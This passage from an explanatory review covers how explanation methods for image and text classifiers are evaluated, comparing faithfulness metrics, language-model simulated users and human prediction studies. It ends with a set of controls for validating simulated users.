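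SURF may also be a harsh test of CRAFT because CRAFT's importance scores are shares of variance, not meant as weights in a sum. If someone claims that CRAFT fully accounts for the output, Kumar and Ahuja could fairly reply that a reader has no other numbers to work with. But a person can learn from a group of crops that snow matters without adding up any scores. Kumar and Ahuja limit SURF to the last layer and recommend pairing it with a test of whether people can understand the explanation. They did not compare SURF with people's predictions, so nobody knows whether a low SURF error goes with high Utility.

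### Concepts that aren't in the picture

A concept can also have a misleading name. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) proposes three metrics for named concepts and applies them to bird photographs in which people labelled the visible features and their positions. The concept existence metric is the share of a prediction's most important concepts that are in the photograph. If two of the top five are there, the score is 0.4. The concept location metric checks whether a concept's heatmap falls near the right part of the bird. The third metric compares a concept's weights across the classes with how strongly annotators associate the concept with each class.

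Aysel and colleagues tested Post-hoc CBM, which adds a layer of named concepts to an existing network. In many cases, even the most important concepts were missing from the photograph. When a concept was present, its heatmap often covered the whole bird or marked the wrong part. They trace this partly to concepts that tend to occur together, since a network may not learn to distinguish two features that always appear on the same birds.

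Post-hoc CBM computes its answer from its concept values, so they drive the output even when their names have low existence scores. The problem is that a bad name directs people to the wrong feature. If a value named "striped wing" actually tracks the bird's size, someone who reads the name will look for stripes in the next photograph and predict the wrong answer. These metrics are therefore an inexpensive way to reject bad names before a study, but they need annotated images and can't evaluate a concept for which people have no word.

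### Why faithfulness still matters

Colin and colleagues do not conclude from the weak link between Deletion and Utility that faithfulness is unimportant. They point out that a simplified explanation can be easy to grasp and still mislead people about the model. For example, if a husky classifier uses the snow but the map highlights the animal's face, someone who believes the map will still correctly predict "husky" for a husky in the snow.

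A faithfulness metric can cover thousands of images, including kinds of photograph that a small test set may lack. It can also help explain a low Utility score by showing whether the explanation was wrong. A sensible order is to discard explanations that do no better than random ones on a sound faithfulness metric, then test the rest for usefulness.

### A language model as the participant

*ConSim* applies the prediction study to text classifiers, such as one that predicts a person's occupation from their biography. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) describe the original procedure and repeat it with changes.

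The researchers split the classifier and factorise its activations, much as CRAFT does for images. They describe each concept by the words that activate it most and estimate how much it contributes to each class. They then choose 40 texts, half of which the classifier got right, and use 20 for learning and 20 for the test.

The language model's prompt always starts with the task and the names of the classes. Depending on the condition, the researchers add a list of the most important concepts for each class, the 20 learning texts with the classifier's answers, and the concepts behind each of those answers. One baseline prompt contains only the task, and another also contains the learning texts and answers. The language model then predicts the classifier's answers to the 20 test texts, which come without explanations, and is scored on the share it gets right.

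The researchers rank the methods by comparing them in pairs, on the same texts and with the same type of prompt, and counting how many other methods each one beats. In the original study, which used GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user, non-negative factorisation, sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis ranked highest. Two older techniques for summarising data, principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD), did worse than giving no explanation.

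The new study covered six datasets and used Qwen-3.5-9B as its main simulator. It broadly reproduced the original ranking, with PCA and SVD again near the bottom. Poché and Jourdan had both worked on the original study, so the replication was not independent, but they had little to gain from the problems they found.

### Predictions that bypass the explanation

The additional controls are the most valuable part of the new study. With only the task and the class names, simulators already scored above 0.7 on several datasets. They had seen none of the classifier's answers. Since always naming the true class gives only 0.5 on a balanced test, a simulator that scored 0.7 must have predicted at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors:

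$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$$

Balancing the classifier's right and wrong answers keeps prior knowledge out of the score only if the simulator's own mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. If a surgeon's biography reads like a physician's, both may label it "physician", and the simulator then gets credit for understanding the classifier when it may only have made the same mistake.

On IMDB film reviews, the simulators failed in the opposite way, judging the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. When given only the task, or the task and a list of concepts, every simulator agreed with the true labels more than 90 per cent of the time. Across all prompts, their agreement with the classifier was only 45 to 53 per cent.

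Explanations had little effect on the simulators. For three of the four, concepts generally raised the score by one to three points over the matching baseline. Attribution methods helped one simulator significantly, and written rationales helped none. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with every type of explanation, though not significantly in one case. Averaged over the four simulators, predictions made with different prompts agreed 77 to 90 per cent of the time.

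The score could stay the same even when one method's concepts were much better than another's. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, the sparse autoencoder described "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while SVD offered only "Scholarship", "Professor" and similar words as evidence against the class. Both methods had an average score of 0.712. Telling the simulators explicitly to imitate another classifier didn't solve the problem and generally lowered their scores.

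Poché and colleagues' shortcut hypothesis is that the simulator mostly solves the classification task itself and adjusts its answer slightly after reading the explanation. They acknowledge that the results don't prove the explanations go unused. Explanations helped most clearly with similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators did worse without them.

To guard against the shortcut, *ConSim* replaces the class names with labels such as "Class 0", so the simulator has to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations. To test this defence, Poché and colleagues added a control that uses the class names themselves as concepts. For example, it associates "Class 0" with "surgeon" but contains no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons.

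When the class names were hidden, this control beat every real method, scoring 2.2 points higher than the sparse autoencoder and 13.8 points higher than no explanation. When the names were visible, its advantage over no explanation was only 0.2 points. Hiding the class names replaces one shortcut with another, because an explanation can then score well just by revealing what the labels mean. Masking the class names in the explanation wouldn't fully solve this, since words like "scalpel" and "operation" would still give the meaning away.

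These results come from simulators with at most 15 billion parameters and no extended reasoning. A larger model might make better use of explanations, but it might also solve the task better without them. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have ranked the methods differently.

### People and language-model judges compared

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) includes a direct comparison with people. It tests explanations that language models write about their own answers. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. They then made the prediction again with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

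With explanations, people's accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, about 14 more correct answers out of 700. This may be due to chance, or to practice, since the round with explanations came second. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Some explanations led people away from a correct answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth present this as a case where a plausible detail had no bearing on the model's next answer.

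Language-model judges gained much more than people, who showed almost no benefit. Across the explanations of three models, a weaker judge improved by about 30 points and a stronger one by about 15. The comparison isn't exact, because people saw only a subset of GPT-4's explanations. The judges could also decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from answering more often. Even so, a developer who relied on the judges would expect the explanations to help people much more than they did.

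On the questions that people also answered, the judge agreed with the person 60.1 per cent of the time without explanations and 59.1 per cent with them, compared with 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The judges and the people also differed in where explanations helped. People gained most, 6 points, on follow-up questions with added background facts. The stronger judge had little room to improve on these because it already did well without explanations.

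*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), by the same researchers, compared attribution put into words with models' own rationales, without human participants. Three language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A judge, GPT-5-mini, saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to another about the same passage. The researchers repeated the test for Llama-3-8B with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of answers the judge predicted exactly.

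| Explanation of Llama's answer | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 17.9 |
| Sentence with the highest attribution | 16.9 | 3.9 |
| Random sentence | 4.5 | not tested |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent text | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Word with the highest attribution | −0.3 | −0.1 |

With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the sentence chosen by attribution added almost four times as much as the random control sentence, so the choice of sentence mattered. With DeepSeek-R1, most of that advantage disappeared. Both judges ranked step-by-step reasoning first, so that result is more robust than the size of the benefit from attribution.

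The top result may still reveal little about how Llama works. Llama's reasoning also helped the judge predict the other models' answers, with an average gain of 18.2 points, about three-quarters of the gain for Llama itself. Much of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage. This is more likely because the study's published prompt template has no place for the passage, although its formulas include the passage in the judge's input. If the judge saw only what is in the template, any explanation that quotes the passage could help it answer the next question.

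Hong and Roth also trained small models to imitate the question-answering models, with and without their explanations. Step-by-step reasoning helped the small models too. The results for attribution correlated weakly or negatively with the judge's scores, so two automatic substitutes for people can give conflicting results.

### Validating a simulated user

Before using a simulated user to compare methods, researchers should find out whether it responds to the content of explanations. The conditions below would test this if they all use the same texts or images and explanations of similar length.

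| Condition | What the simulator receives | What the score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | The task and the class names | How well it predicts with no information about the model |
| No explanation | The same, with examples and the model's answers | The baseline for every explanation |
| Shuffled explanations | Real explanations attached to the wrong examples or classes | Whether it matters which explanation goes with which answer |
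| Random explanations | Random words, sentences or concepts in the usual format | Whether any extra text raises the score |
| Another model's explanations | Real explanations of a different model | How much of the gain comes from the task |
| Answer key | The class names as concepts | How much a method can gain by revealing hidden labels |
| Rule in plain words | A true description of the model's rule | Whether the simulator can use a good explanation |

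A method should beat both the random and the shuffled explanations. If shuffling makes no difference, the simulator isn't using the connection between explanations and answers. The last condition tests whether the simulator can use the model's rule when it is stated plainly, so it requires a model whose rule the researchers know, such as a classifier with a planted bias. If the simulator fails this test, every method will look useless.

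Next, people and the simulator should do the same prediction study, with several methods and the same test items. The most important question is whether both produce the same ranking of the methods. A few methods aren't enough to be sure, because a simulator that ranked three methods at random would match the human order one time in six. Five methods have 120 possible orders, and five of these either match the human order or differ from it by a single swap of two neighbours, so a random ranking would come this close about 4 per cent of the time.

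The ranking from human participants is uncertain. On the leaves, chance could easily have put CRAFT ahead of the plain gradient, so a simulator that reversed them would not be meaningfully wrong. Researchers should focus on pairs of methods with clearly different human results, such as Grad-CAM and the plain gradient on the huskies. They should also compare the size of the gains, because Hong and Roth's judges would have greatly overstated the benefit to people even if they had ranked every explanation correctly.

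Agreement on individual answers is a stricter test. The right standard is how often two people agree, since no simulator can be expected to match a person better than another person does. Checking whether the simulator makes the same mistakes as people is particularly informative.

A successful check applies only to the task, type of explanation and simulator it tested. The human ranking can change between tasks, as the plain gradient's position did between the huskies and the leaves. A new version of a language model can also contain more information about the task or follow instructions differently. Poché and colleagues recommend using several simulators and reporting each one's results separately, including more examples of the classifier's errors, and choosing tasks that a language model can't easily solve from its training alone.

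For image explanations, a language model that accepts images could replace the participants in the studies by Colin and colleagues and by Fel and colleagues, and its results could be compared with theirs. The husky scenario would be a poor choice because the story of the wolves in the snow is well known and probably in the model's training data. A newly planted bias would be a better test.

### Decisions a simulated user can support

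A simulated user that passes these checks can help a developer discard weak methods. If a method does no better than random explanations with several simulators, and all of those simulators can use the plain rule, it probably isn't worth spending $50 on participants to test it. PCA and SVD are good candidates to reject early in text classification, since they ranked near the bottom in both *ConSim* studies. This screening will occasionally discard an explanation that people would have found useful, especially a picture whose pattern is obvious to people but not to the simulator.

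Simulated users are also useful for preparing a study with people. Researchers can use them to check whether an explanation reveals hidden labels, or whether the test items are so easy that no explanation could improve the score. They can also try hundreds of versions of the instructions and keep a few for a pilot study. Mistakes at this stage do little harm, because people will test the result.

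Choosing between two good methods still requires human participants, because a lead of one or two points with a simulator is no larger than the effects that Poché and colleagues found to vary between simulators. Any claim that an explanation helps doctors catch errors, or stops people from trusting a biased model, also needs to be tested with the people concerned. For example, the judges' accuracy scores did not reveal the risk seen in the volunteers who became more confident without becoming much more accurate.
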